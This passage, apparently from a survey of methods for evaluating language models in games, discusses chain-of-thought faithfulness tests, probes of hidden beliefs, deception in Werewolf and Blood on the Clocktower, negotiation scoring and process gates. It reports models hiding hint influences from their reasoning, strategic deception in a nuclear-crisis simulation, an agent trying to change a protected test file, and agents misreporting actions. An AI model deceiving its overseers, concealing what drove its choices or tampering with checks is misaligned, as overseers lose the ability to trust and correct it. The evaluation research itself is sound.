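Wang next checked whether the stated decision followed from the reasoning. Haiku had to write down its chance of winning, the pot odds (the price of calling as a share of the pot after the call), a rule and a decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than five percentage points above them, and otherwise call. In one case, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning and pot odds of 16.7%, and restated the rule correctly. The rule required a raise, but Haiku called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

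Haiku departed from the reference move in 731 of 1,928 decisions, and Wang could classify 653 of them. Of those, about 38% came from a poor estimate of the chance of winning, 33% came from misapplying the rule, and 29% were close decisions. DeepSeek misapplied the rule in only 8% of its classified errors, so this weakness varies between models.

Nearly all of Haiku's misapplications (99.5%) were more cautious than the rule. Wang attributes this to hedging, and telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. But the rule also leaves little room for errors in the other direction. With no bet to call, the pot odds are zero, and the rule requires a raise whenever the chance of winning is above 5%. Good players often check in that position, so some of Haiku's departures may have been better poker than the rule, though they still show that its decisions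 didn't follow from its written reasoning.

### Editing and cutting the trace

A model could also choose a move first and then write an argument to support it. An evaluator can test for this by changing the argument and checking whether the move changes.

In the earlier poker hand, nine of the 46 unseen cards win, the pot holds 100 chips and calling costs 20. The evaluator stops the model just before it decides, edits one sentence of the trace, and lets it continue.

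| Version | Sentence in the trace | Move that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Nine of the 46 unseen cards win." | Call, for an average gain of 3.5 chips |
| Changed number | "Two of the 46 unseen cards win." | Fold, since calling would lose 14.8 chips on average |
| Paraphrase | "There are 46 unseen cards, and nine of them win." | Call |

The paraphrase serves as a control. If the model folds in 60 of 100 trials with the changed number and in 15 of 100 with the paraphrase, the new number accounts for about 45 percentage points of the folding. The other 15 points come from randomness or from the interruption itself.

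*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar placebo in tasks where a program can recompute the right answer after one value changes. It scores every trace, because keeping only those that led to correct answers would give an unrepresentative sample. Its main analysis counts unreadable answers as failures. This gives a larger estimated gap than excluding them, so an evaluator should report both figures.

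It also helps to predict which answer an edit to the written reasoning should produce. An edit that merely confuses the model may also change its move, but usually not to the predicted one. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore counts a change only if the model switches to a specific target answer.

A model that makes the same move after an edit may have noticed the mistake. In the poker hand, it can still see its cards in the prompt and count the hearts again. The evaluator should therefore read what the model writes after the edit. A model that corrects the number is checking its work, while one that accepts the number and still calls probably isn't using it to decide.

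Cutting the trace short tests the reasoning without using false statements. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) stops the trace at successive points and measures how confident the model already is in its answer. If the model would call after its first sentence, the calculation that follows probably didn't produce the call. *Thought Branches* (2025) has the model continue many times from different points in a trace, which can show where an outside influence begins to shift the answers.

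These methods require control over the model's thinking text, which developers of closed models often don't allow. Asking the model afterwards is a poor substitute. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted invented reasons into models' thinking, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer, and found that the models' explanations generally didn't mention this influence.

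### Recovering a chess move from its explanation

*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) uses a test that needs only the visible explanation. GPT-4.1-mini chose and explained moves in 200 endgame puzzles. Parfenova then removed the moves from the explanations and asked a second model to identify the move each one was meant to justify. If an explanation contains the real reasons for a move, a reader should be able to identify the move from it.

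A second copy of GPT-4.1-mini recovered 38% to 40% of the moves, but two other models recovered only 6% to 10%. The copy may have done better partly because it would have liked the same moves without any explanation. Parfenova checked how well the other two models could guess from the position alone, using 50 of the puzzles:

| Second model | Position only | With the explanation, moves removed | With the full explanation |
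|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.7% | 7.3% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.7% | 2.0% | 73.7% |

The explanations helped mainly because they named the move. This may reflect the readers' weakness at chess as much as the content of the explanations, since both models often failed to produce a readable move. A strong chess player might recover far more from the same text.

Parfenova also found that irrelevant reasoning can affect a model's choice of move. For two of the three explanation styles, the correct move appeared among Qwen2.5-32B's top three choices 16 to 18 percentage points less often when the model was given an explanation from a different puzzle.

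### Planting a hint

The tests so far examine what a trace contains. To find influences that a trace leaves out, researchers plant one themselves:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. They ask it again with a hint that favours a particular answer.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint.

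Anthropic researchers ran an influential version of this test in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model family and training method predicted it better than size did. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between studies mean little.

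Which text the evaluator can see matters even more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint only in its thinking, and in 11.8% it didn't mention the hint at all. Someone who read only the final answers would have seen no mention of the hint in about two thirds of the cases. This is a serious problem for evaluations of models whose developers hide the thinking text.

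In a long game, a model may learn about its opponent from a notes file or a lookup tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of information affects what appears in the reasoning trace. They gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a person's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails.

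They then calculated how often an answer followed the preference without the trace recording a decision to do so:

unstated influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace states the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those traces state the decision, then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers follow the cue without stating the decision. In all 15 models, traces stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool or when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between the two sources ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The formula probably overstates the cue's influence, because some answers would have taken the preferred side anyway. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model already took a firm position without the cue.

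### Is an unmentioned hint a sign of unfaithful reasoning?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A short text can't record everything that happens inside a model. In some models, more than half of the traces that a hint test had marked as unfaithful were faithful by other measures. When allowed more computation, models mentioned hints far more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

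*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposes treating a trace as a scratchpad for long calculations and asking whether it contains enough information to monitor the model. METR's experiments suggest that it might.

A model can adopt a hinted answer in one step, without writing anything down. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models often used a plain answer without mentioning it but were more likely to mention a hint in the form of an equation. By the same logic, a trace may be more informative about a poker decision that needs a long calculation than about a familiar opening move. Incomplete traces are still a problem for an evaluator who wants to know why a model made a particular move, because they may omit the reason.

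### Reading beliefs from inside the model

With an open-weight model, researchers can also look for information that the model never writes down. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu did this with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three games:

- **Repeated matrix games**, in which each player chooses A or B every round. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model doesn't know.
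- **A larger Kuhn poker**, with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting.
- **The Chameleon**, in which all players but one know a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know the word.

The models had to reply with only a move or a clue, so there were no reasoning traces. Just before each reply, the researchers copied the model's hidden state, which is a list of several thousand numbers that the model computes while reading the prompt. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple program that predicts a hidden fact about the game from those numbers:

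belief = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, and training adjusts the weights W and b to make the predictions accurate. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. For example, if the probe gives the opponent's action A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the decoded belief is 69% for A and 31% for B. The language model stays unchanged. The researchers tested the probe on games they hadn't used to train it and, for comparison, asked the model to state the same belief in words.

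The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones for four of the five hidden facts: the opponent's strategy and the Nash equilibrium in the matrix games, the opponent's card in poker, and the identity of the chameleon. The stated beliefs were more accurate only for the secret word, where the researchers had to use a cruder decoding method without a trained probe. A model may therefore have better information than its stated belief suggests.

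A probe could, in principle, compute the answer itself rather than read it from the model's hidden states. The researchers checked this for Llama by training an equally simple program on the payoffs and past moves instead. This program was almost as good as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past moves. But it was no better than chance at finding the equilibrium, while the probe was much better, so the model must have done some of the computation.

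### How beliefs drift during a game

The decoded beliefs became less reliable as games went on. In one version of the matrix game, the model is told in the prompt that its opponent is one of two types. The first plays A 28% of the time and the second 63%. If the model starts with a 50% probability for each type and the opponent plays A, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the second type by 0.63 / 0.28 = 2.25, which raises its probability to 69%. A model that changes its log odds by only half as much ends up at 60%.

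Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between the models' changes in belief and the changes that Bayes' rule requires. For decoded beliefs, the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games. The changes also shrank. Llama adjusted its beliefs by roughly the right amount in early rounds but reacted too little to new evidence later. An evaluator who used only single short matches would miss this.

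### From beliefs to moves

To test whether the decoded beliefs affect the moves, the researchers added the probe's direction to the model's hidden state, a technique called steering. For example, they pushed a model towards believing that its opponent held a high card, then compared its play with how it played when the opponent really held one.

Steering had a weak effect. In the matrix games, it moved play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to chance. The result was also close to chance in The Chameleon, possibly because the method for finding the secret word was cruder.

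The researchers then calculated what a player would earn in the matrix games by choosing the best response to the decoded belief. This beat the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's own play got only 34.4% of the way from random play to the best possible result, and acting on its decoded beliefs would have taken it about 97.5% of the way. Choosing the best response to the stated beliefs would also have raised payoffs.

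The 95% figure covers only the matrix games and includes small gains as well as large ones. Part of the loss has little to do with beliefs. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, and in about half of all such games one action gives a player more points whatever the opponent does. In their example prompt, B gives 9.6 or 7.9 points and A gives 4.2 or 4.4, so a player can choose B without thinking about the opponent, and a model that chooses A has failed to compare payoffs.

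Some of the errors came from a preference for the letter A. When A was the best response, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but its probabilities were much less extreme when the best response was B. The preference for A remained when the researchers listed B first. Adding the decoded belief to the prompt reduced the bias but didn't reliably increase payoffs.

### Objections to the probes

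A probe may find information that the model never uses. In that case, "belief" is a misleading word, and we would expect steering to have a weak effect. Sobotka and colleagues reply that they define a belief only as accurate information that a simple program can read at the moment of choice. Their payoff comparison doesn't depend on how the model uses that information, and the same gap appears with beliefs that the model states.

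The reply supports the claim that these models play worse than their information allows, but it doesn't show that a model held a belief in the ordinary sense and then ignored it. The researchers also leave open where inside the model the failure happens. One of their results suggests that good play doesn't always depend on such a belief. In a version where the opponent's type was especially hard to decode, Llama still chose the best response 94% of the time.

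Another objection is that the three models are fairly small and had no chance to reason in writing. The researchers couldn't probe closed models, but they repeated the tests of stated beliefs with GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last two reasoned before answering. Their beliefs drifted more slowly, and the preference for certain letters mostly disappeared.

For GPT-5.4 mini, the best response to its own stated belief improved payoffs in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. The gap is therefore much smaller in this newer model, at least in simple games. These tests don't show whether the model also has internal information that it doesn't state.

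### Testing a closed model

An evaluator without access to a model's internals can still change the game's setup and compare the resulting moves and traces. Suppose a model's pre-match notes sometimes include the line "this opponent folds to large bets". The model bets large in 30 of 100 matches without the line and in 70 of 100 with it, but mentions the line in only 15 of those 70 traces. The line caused about 40 extra large bets, so it must have influenced at least 25 or so without appearing in the trace. This test works only if the line changes how often the model bets large, because otherwise there is no influence to disclose.

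Evaluators can also test whether a trace helps predict what the model will do in a related situation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had a second model predict how the first would answer a related question, with and without seeing its explanation. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. In poker, an evaluator could change one card or the bet size and have the second model predict the player's new move. If it predicts 60% of the new moves correctly without the trace and 75% with it, the trace contains information about how the player decides, even if it leaves some things out.

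Such tests are still necessary despite developers' own reports. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI publish some faithfulness results but measure faithfulness differently, and no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of results.

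## Games decided by talk: bluffing, negotiation and hidden roles

In a negotiation or a hidden-role party game, players make most of their important moves by talking. No solver can calculate the best thing to say, because that depends on how the listeners react, so evaluators can't measure regret as they do in poker or chess. They can still use match results, votes, prices and the models' private reasoning.

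In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and know who the other werewolves are, while the villagers know only their own roles. The werewolves kill a player each night, and each day the group discusses who the werewolves might be and votes to remove someone. Google added the game to Game Arena to test communication, negotiation and the handling of ambiguity, skills it considers necessary for future AI assistants. Blood on the Clocktower is a similar but more complicated game in which every player's role has its own special ability.

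### Team results and individual skill

A werewolf can win because it argued well, because its partner did, or because the villagers turned on each other, so a team's win rate is weak evidence about any one player.

The roles also have unequal chances of winning. Suppose werewolves win 60% of games between evenly matched teams. Two equally good models play 40 games each, but one is a werewolf in 30 of them and the other in only 10. The first model should win 22 games and the second 18, a gap of ten percentage points due entirely to role assignment. If the evaluator calculates a win rate for each role and averages the two, both models should get 50%.

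The usual precaution is to have every model play each role equally often. The Decoder describes a Werewolf benchmark from the company Foaster in which every pair of 2025 models played ten games per role, and each model received separate ratings as a werewolf and as a villager. Ten games are too few to compare two models directly, since seven wins out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval for the win rate of about 35% to 93%. The ratings therefore rely on pooling results against many opponents.

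Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* describes mirrored games of Blood on the Clocktower, in which the roles stay the same and the two models swap teams. In spring 2026, Clocktower Radio's top two models had almost the same rating, 1747 for Kimi K2.6 and 1743 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Kimi won 76% of its games on the good team and 74% on the evil team, while MiMo won 88% and 58%. MiMo may be better at finding liars than at lying, but it had played only 26 matches and Kimi 34, so the differences between the models could be due to chance.

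An evaluator can measure one player's contribution by keeping the other players fixed. The post *hidden role games as a trusted model eval*, on the online forum *LessWrong*, starts with a table of GPT-5-mini players whose win rates are known and replaces one player at a time with another model. The players use pseudonyms, so the others don't know which model has joined. Players have no information on which to base their night actions, so the harness chooses these at random, which makes it easier to repeat games under the same conditions.

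Suppose the werewolves at such a table normally win 40% of games, and they win 52 of 100 after a new model takes one of their seats. The 95% interval for the new win rate is about 42% to 62%, so the improvement is only just distinguishable from zero. The result also applies only to this table. A confident liar may do very well against gullible players and badly against sceptical ones, so testing the model at two or more tables with different kinds of listener would be sensible.

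Evaluators can also score players individually. The thesis *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* does this for Secret Hitler, in which a secret group of fascists tries to take power from a liberal majority. Besides wins, it measures how accurately a player identifies the others' roles, how well the player sustains its deceptions and how much it affects the state of the game. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a memory improved the models' results, and win rates in the fascist roles were up to 23.2% lower.

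### Patel's Clocktower tests

In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower against each other. The evil players, one of whom is the Demon, know who their teammates are, while the good players know only their own roles. Everyone votes on an execution each day, and the Demon secretly kills a player each night. The good team wins if it executes the Demon before the evil team has killed off the good players. Some roles give players information, but it can be misleading because an evil player has interfered or because of the rules themselves.

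The ratings come from 386 games in which copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team, so each win can be credited to a single model. But the ratings measure how well a model works with copies of itself, which may be easier than working with other models because each player can guess how its teammates will reason. Patel spent about $20,000, including the cost of building the harness, or roughly $50 per rated game, which helps explain why samples in this kind of test are small.

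GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the highest rating. It was about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and by the Elo formula it should win 92% of games between them. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish summary of the tests, reports that Astra was also 580 points above GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model from March. Blanco attributes OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic to play on the good team, where OpenAI's models were more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. The two companies' models were nearly level on the evil team. The overall rating combines both roles, so it does not show that Astra's main strength was being hard to fool rather than lying well.

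The transcripts show how the teams won. In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who might be evil. A teammate whose ability worked even after death sent the Demon a private message, suggesting itself as the player to accuse. The good players executed that teammate, and another player's ability then confirmed that the executed player had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

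The good players' mistake was to treat a correct accusation as near-proof of honesty. Suppose they initially think there is a 70% chance that the supposed Investigator is honest. An honest Investigator accuses a real evil player half the time, and a liar does so 10% of the time. Once the accusation proves correct, the probability of honesty is

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 92%

If liars sacrifice a teammate 40% of the time, the same calculation gives only 74%. The right amount of trust therefore depends on how often this opponent sacrifices a teammate, and the bluff could fail against a team that expects it.

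In another game, Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6, and the good players had correctly identified the Demon. One evil player would become the new Demon if the old one died, and it noted in its private reasoning that the others would have no way of knowing. It joined the calls to execute the Demon and proposed that, if the game continued, they next execute the player who claimed to be the Saint, a good role whose execution makes the evil team win immediately. The Saint agreed, expecting the first execution to end the game.

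The evil player's private reasoning shows that it voted to kill its own Demon as part of a plan. Someone who saw only the votes would count this as a blunder. But Patel chose these games because they were impressive, so they show what the models can do, but not how often they do it. Blanco reports that 538 games are available online with the players' full reasoning. An evaluator could draw a random sample and count how often evil players sacrifice a teammate and how often the good team trusts the accuser afterwards.

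### Separating the parts of a negotiation

Negotiation is easier to score because the evaluator can set what each outcome is worth to each side. The relevant measures are how much a player gains, how much the two players gain together, and whether a player accepts less than it could get by walking away.

Suppose a seller has a machine it could sell elsewhere for $60. The machine is worth $100 to the buyer, or $130 with a warranty, which costs the seller $10 to provide. If they don't reach a deal, the buyer gains nothing.

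| Deal | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Joint value | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90, no warranty | $30 | $10 | $40 | 75% |
| $90, with warranty | $20 | $40 | $60 | 33% |
| $110, with warranty | $40 | $20 | $60 | 67% |
| $55, no warranty | −$5 | $45 | $40 | Negative |

Both players are $10 better off with the $110 deal than with the $90 deal without a warranty, although the seller's share is smaller. A score based only on shares would favour the worse deal. In the last row, the seller accepts less than its walk-away value. The joint value is still $40, so an evaluator who looked only at joint value would miss the mistake.

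One of the six new games Shadarevian and colleagues built with the GENSTRAT engine is a contract negotiation. Two players with private values negotiate over four issues and can use options such as warranties and escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part. They can also exchange non-binding messages. Ten models played the game in paired deals.

The models' own earnings had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the betting-game leaderboard, so models that were good at the card games also tended to earn more here. The correlation for joint value, measured relative to having no deal, was only 0.54, which isn't statistically significant at the 5% level with ten models. The results support the claim that the leaderboard predicts which models will get more out of a deal, but not that it predicts which models will make deals that are better for both sides.

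The middle of the ranking is also uncertain, with six models scoring between −0.08 and +0.04 standard deviations of the payoff under random play. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 were clearly ahead, at 0.35 and 0.28, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5 were well behind.

These strengths are based on the difference between the two players' payoffs. In the machine example, the difference is $20 both for the $90 deal without a warranty and for the $110 deal with one, even though both players prefer the second. That makes it important to report joint value separately.

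With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals below their walk-away value. This is a useful measure because, in a single negotiation with known values, accepting such a deal is a clear mistake. The model may have added up the values of the four issues incorrectly, or it may have calculated the total correctly but accepted the deal under pressure. An evaluator could find out which happened by asking the model to calculate the offer's value before it replies.

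### Telling a planned bluff from a mistake

A player that announces one thing and does another may be bluffing, or it may have changed its mind or misunderstood its options. Evaluators can try to tell which by comparing its public message with its private reasoning.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) recorded models' reasoning, public signals and private actions in a simulated nuclear crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns and about 780,000 words of reasoning. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next action, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides chose at the same time.

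The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each one a number to measure the gap between signal and action, but the models saw only written descriptions. A model might therefore have misjudged which of two options was more aggressive.

Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their signals 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini's matched 50% of the time. Claude's matched 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once the crisis reached the nuclear level, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

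The pattern fits that interpretation, but the main quotation Payne gives is weaker evidence. In one game, Claude signalled nuclear posturing (175 on Payne's scale) and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike (850). It explained that it was going well beyond what it expected its opponent to do because its military position was catastrophic. This explanation shows that the escalation was deliberate, but it doesn't show that Claude had planned to mislead its opponent, because it doesn't mention the signal. That may be because the prompt asked the models to explain differences between their forecast and their action.

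Accidents can also make a model's action differ from its signal. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected player knew. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 signalled and chose 725, an expanded nuclear campaign, but the simulation raised the action to 1,000, all-out nuclear war. In its private reasoning, the model described strikes limited to military targets. The record shows a signal of 725 and an action of 1,000, which looks like a serious deception, and a footnote in the paper wrongly lists 1,000 as the model's own choice.

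An evaluator could classify the cases as follows, always using the action the model chose and not the one that the simulation carried out.

| Signal and chosen action | Private reasoning | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Different | The model wants its rival to believe the signal | Planned bluff |
| Different | The model treats the two options as equivalent | Mistake |
| Different | The model explains the action but not the signal | Unclear |
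| The same, but the simulation changes the action | The model describes the action it chose | Accident |

Without the "unclear" row, graders may count every gap as a bluff. Even a clear statement of intent is not conclusive, because the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the move.

Opponents see only the public record, and they can misread it. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's mismatched signals to "poor self-calibration", as if Claude couldn't predict or control its own escalation. Payne calls this projection, meaning that GPT-5.2 assumed Claude valued consistency as much as GPT-5.2 did. If the mismatches were deliberate, Claude's deception worked partly because GPT-5.2 mistook it for incompetence. A measure of successful deception should therefore include what the listener believed, which evaluators can get from the listener's private reasoning and forecasts.

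### Rating the effect of a single statement

Many conversations have no hidden action to compare with what the speaker says. An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular answer helped the speaker could still ask people or an LLM judge to rate it.

*Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) used cross-examinations from three famous American trials (the West Memphis Three, O.J. Simpson and Enron) to test whether models can do this. Cross-examination is a good test because the two sides clearly want opposite things. The transcripts contain 3,325 question-answer pairs, and people annotated a subset.

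The researchers define three measures. Benefit at Turn is how much an answer appears to help the speaker's side, and Penalty at Turn is how much it appears to hurt. Normalized Relative Benefit at Turn combines them into a running balance. Scoring benefits and penalties separately makes sense because an evasive answer can help at first and cause problems later.

The prosecutor in the West Memphis Three case asked an expert witness how many states and how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. He replied that no state ever had, which sounded good but left out the courts. When the prosecutor asked again, the witness had to mention a case in which a court had rejected a line of testimony that his own would have supported. A rater who read only the first answer would probably score it too highly.

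Zheng and colleagues found that models generally had a limited understanding of such tactics. In one case, a lawyer asked a flight attendant whether she had falsified an incident report, and she answered that a colleague had once corrected one. GPT-4o identified her answer as evasive and judged that it had hurt her. The researchers consider the answer helpful to her, at least temporarily, because it implies a denial without stating one that the lawyer could disprove.

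Larger models agreed more closely with people, especially about benefits. Models with enhanced reasoning often did worse, particularly at recognizing penalties. They tended to mistake an attempt to limit the damage for the overall effect of an answer, and they had trouble with witnesses who contradicted themselves. A judge that reasons for longer may therefore not be better at this task, although a different prompt might have changed the result.

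The findings are weak evidence about current judges, because the tested models date from 2025 or earlier and models have since become much better at games of deception. But a model that plays these games well may not judge conversations well, so evaluators should still check a new judge against human ratings, preferably on conversations unfamiliar to the model. Most models' training data probably included the outcome of the Simpson trial, which could affect their ratings of the testimony.

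Human ratings also have limits, because they measure how an answer comes across to the raters, and the jury that heard it may have reacted differently. Zheng and colleagues found that their measures predicted conversation outcomes well but not perfectly, and noted that those outcomes are themselves subjective. In a game, evaluators can check ratings against behaviour. They could stop a Clocktower game just before a lie, present the lie to several models, and compare each model's vote with its vote in a version without the lie. This would also show whether the lie was persuasive in general or only to one listener.

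### Should skilled deception raise a score?

A score meant to measure capability should give credit for deception. In Werewolf, a player who admits to being a werewolf is playing badly, and all the players know that the rules allow lying. Without that credit, the score would no longer measure how well a model plays the game. Evaluators would also lose information about how well models deceive, which people need in order to prepare for the safety risk.

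The same skill is a safety hazard, because a model that can coordinate a secret plan with its copies and keep its story consistent under questioning could also do so outside a game. A public leaderboard that rewards this skill gives developers a reason to train for it.

The disagreement depends largely on how well a model's behaviour in a game predicts its behaviour elsewhere. Lying in Werewolf is no more dishonest than bluffing in poker, and a high score as a werewolf doesn't show that a model would lie to its users. But models have deceived others in settings where lying wasn't part of the rules, such as Andon Labs' vending test.

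Both sides could accept separate scores for how well a model deceives, how well it detects deception, and how often it deceives when it has a reasonable honest alternative. Hidden-role games can provide the first two scores if evaluators report each team's results separately, but not the third, because an evil player has to lie. Payne's simulation comes closer to measuring the third because models were free to signal what they intended to do. But asking for a public signal and a private action side by side makes deception an obvious option, so his rates may not hold in settings where nobody suggests it.

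A low deception score may mean that a model is bad at lying, or that it refuses to lie even in a game. To find out which, evaluators can look for refusals in the model's private reasoning and repeat some matches, telling the model in the prompt that all the players have agreed to the rules. If the score rises sharply, the model was probably unwilling to lie in the original matches.

Tests of honesty should include high stakes and time pressure, because an evaluator who had tested Claude or GPT-5.2 only in calm conditions would have badly underestimated what either might do in a crisis. In the early stages of Payne's simulated crises, Claude usually did what it said it would, but later it often acted more aggressively than it had said. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because it held back. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and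 won six of eight. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

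## Combining results and reasoning in one protocol

By this stage an evaluator may have match results, regrets, forecasts, rubric grades and faithfulness tests for every model. If one model does best on all of them, there is little left to decide. Otherwise, the evaluator can report the scores separately, average them with weights, count a result only if the reasoning behind it meets a minimum standard, or fit a statistical model of how process scores relate to results. One report can use several of these methods.

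### Separate columns and weighted scores

Reporting each score in its own column loses no information and lets readers apply their own priorities. In Game Arena, Plomecka and colleagues publish ratings for each game and a skill profile next to the overall rating. But with separate columns, almost any model will look good in one of them. If an evaluator compares ten equally good models on ten unrelated measures, each model has about a 65% chance of leading at least one measure by luck. A reader who has to choose one model must also decide how much each column matters.

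A weighted composite makes that decision explicit:

combined score = w × results + (1 − w) × process

Suppose model A scores 0.80 on results and 0.50 on process, while model B scores 0.60 and 0.75.

| Weight on results, w | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.620 | 0.690 |
| 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| 0.60 | 0.680 | 0.660 |
| 0.70 | 0.710 | 0.645 |

The lead changes hands where A's advantage on results exactly offsets B's advantage on process:

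w = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.20) ≈ 0.56

At that weight, one point on results counts as much as 1.25 points on process. The right ratio depends on what someone wants to use the models for, so it can't be determined from the two models themselves.

Small measurement errors can also change the winner. The lead changes at a weight of 0.50 if B's true process score is 0.70, and at 0.60 if it is 0.80. An evaluator who chose a weight of 0.55 couldn't be sure which model was ahead.

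Rescaling a score has the same effect as changing its weight. Suppose the pool's results range from 0.40 to 0.90, and the evaluator rescales them to range from 0 to 1. The gap between A and B doubles to 0.40, and the lead now changes at a weight of 0.38. If a weak model joins with a result of 0.10, the gap shrinks to 0.25 and the lead changes at 0.50. With a fixed weight of 0.45, adding the weak model would therefore move first place from A to B.

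AdvGameBench, the benchmark that tracks revisions and budgets, has a composite score with several of these problems. Yuan and colleagues report that o3-mini has the highest "composite process score", but they give no formula or weights for it, and they include the win rate in it. They also plot five rescaled measures on a radar chart and treat a larger area as a sign of more robust reasoning, but the area depends on the order of the axes. If a model scores 1 on two measures and 0.2 on the other three, its area is 76% larger when the two high scores are next to each other than when they are apart.

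Models also do better on the chart when they revise less after a failure. In a plain average of the win rate, the share of revisions that succeed and the share of failures left unrevised, Qwen-Max gets 32.8 and Gemini 2 Flash gets 28.2. Qwen-Max is ahead only because it tried to fix fewer of its failures. Gemini won more matches (34.4% against 30.5%), and its revisions succeeded more often (27.1% against 16.9%).

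A composite score can also penalize the same mistake twice if its measures overlap. In AdvGameBench, a plan that goes over budget forfeits the match, so it counts against the model in both the win rate and the over-budget ratio. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their overall rating, which gives every game equal weight even if two games test much the same ability.

A composite score is still useful to someone who must choose between models and can state their priorities in advance. The evaluator should publish the component scores and the weighting at which the top-ranked model changes.

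### A minimum standard

With a weighted average, a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. That seems wrong for some failures, such as reading the opponent's hidden cards. A gate avoids this by giving no credit for a result unless the process met a minimum standard.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, applied a gate to customer-service agents handling simulated requests for a shop and an airline. A success counted only if it passed six checks, including whether the agent followed company policy, reported data accurately and did what it said it had done. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check, and the gate changed the ranking of the three models. It also lowered the share of tasks that the models completed in all four attempts from 18–58% to 2–24%.

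These figures depend on the judge, GPT-5, which was also one of the three models. Strict gates are very sensitive to judging errors. If each of six checks wrongly fails 5% of clean runs, and the errors are independent, 26% of clean runs will fail the gate. A model that never broke a rule would then pass on all four attempts only 29% of the time. Cao and colleagues examined 131 cases by hand and found real violations, as well as contradictions and omissions in the benchmark.

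The score also depends on which violations cancel a success. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 customer-service runs with a perfect outcome score contained at least one procedural violation, so rejecting every run with a violation would leave only ten successes. Some violations, such as skipping a required confirmation, don't change the result, and an evaluator may prefer to count them without cancelling the success.

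*AGIBenchmark* (2026) multiplies three scores for each task: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it followed the required process and whether there is enough evidence of success. In one example, an agent's code passes every test, but the agent had earlier tried to change a protected file. The process score is 0, so the joint score is 0. The benchmark also reports the three scores separately, so a reader can tell this case apart from one in which the code didn't work.

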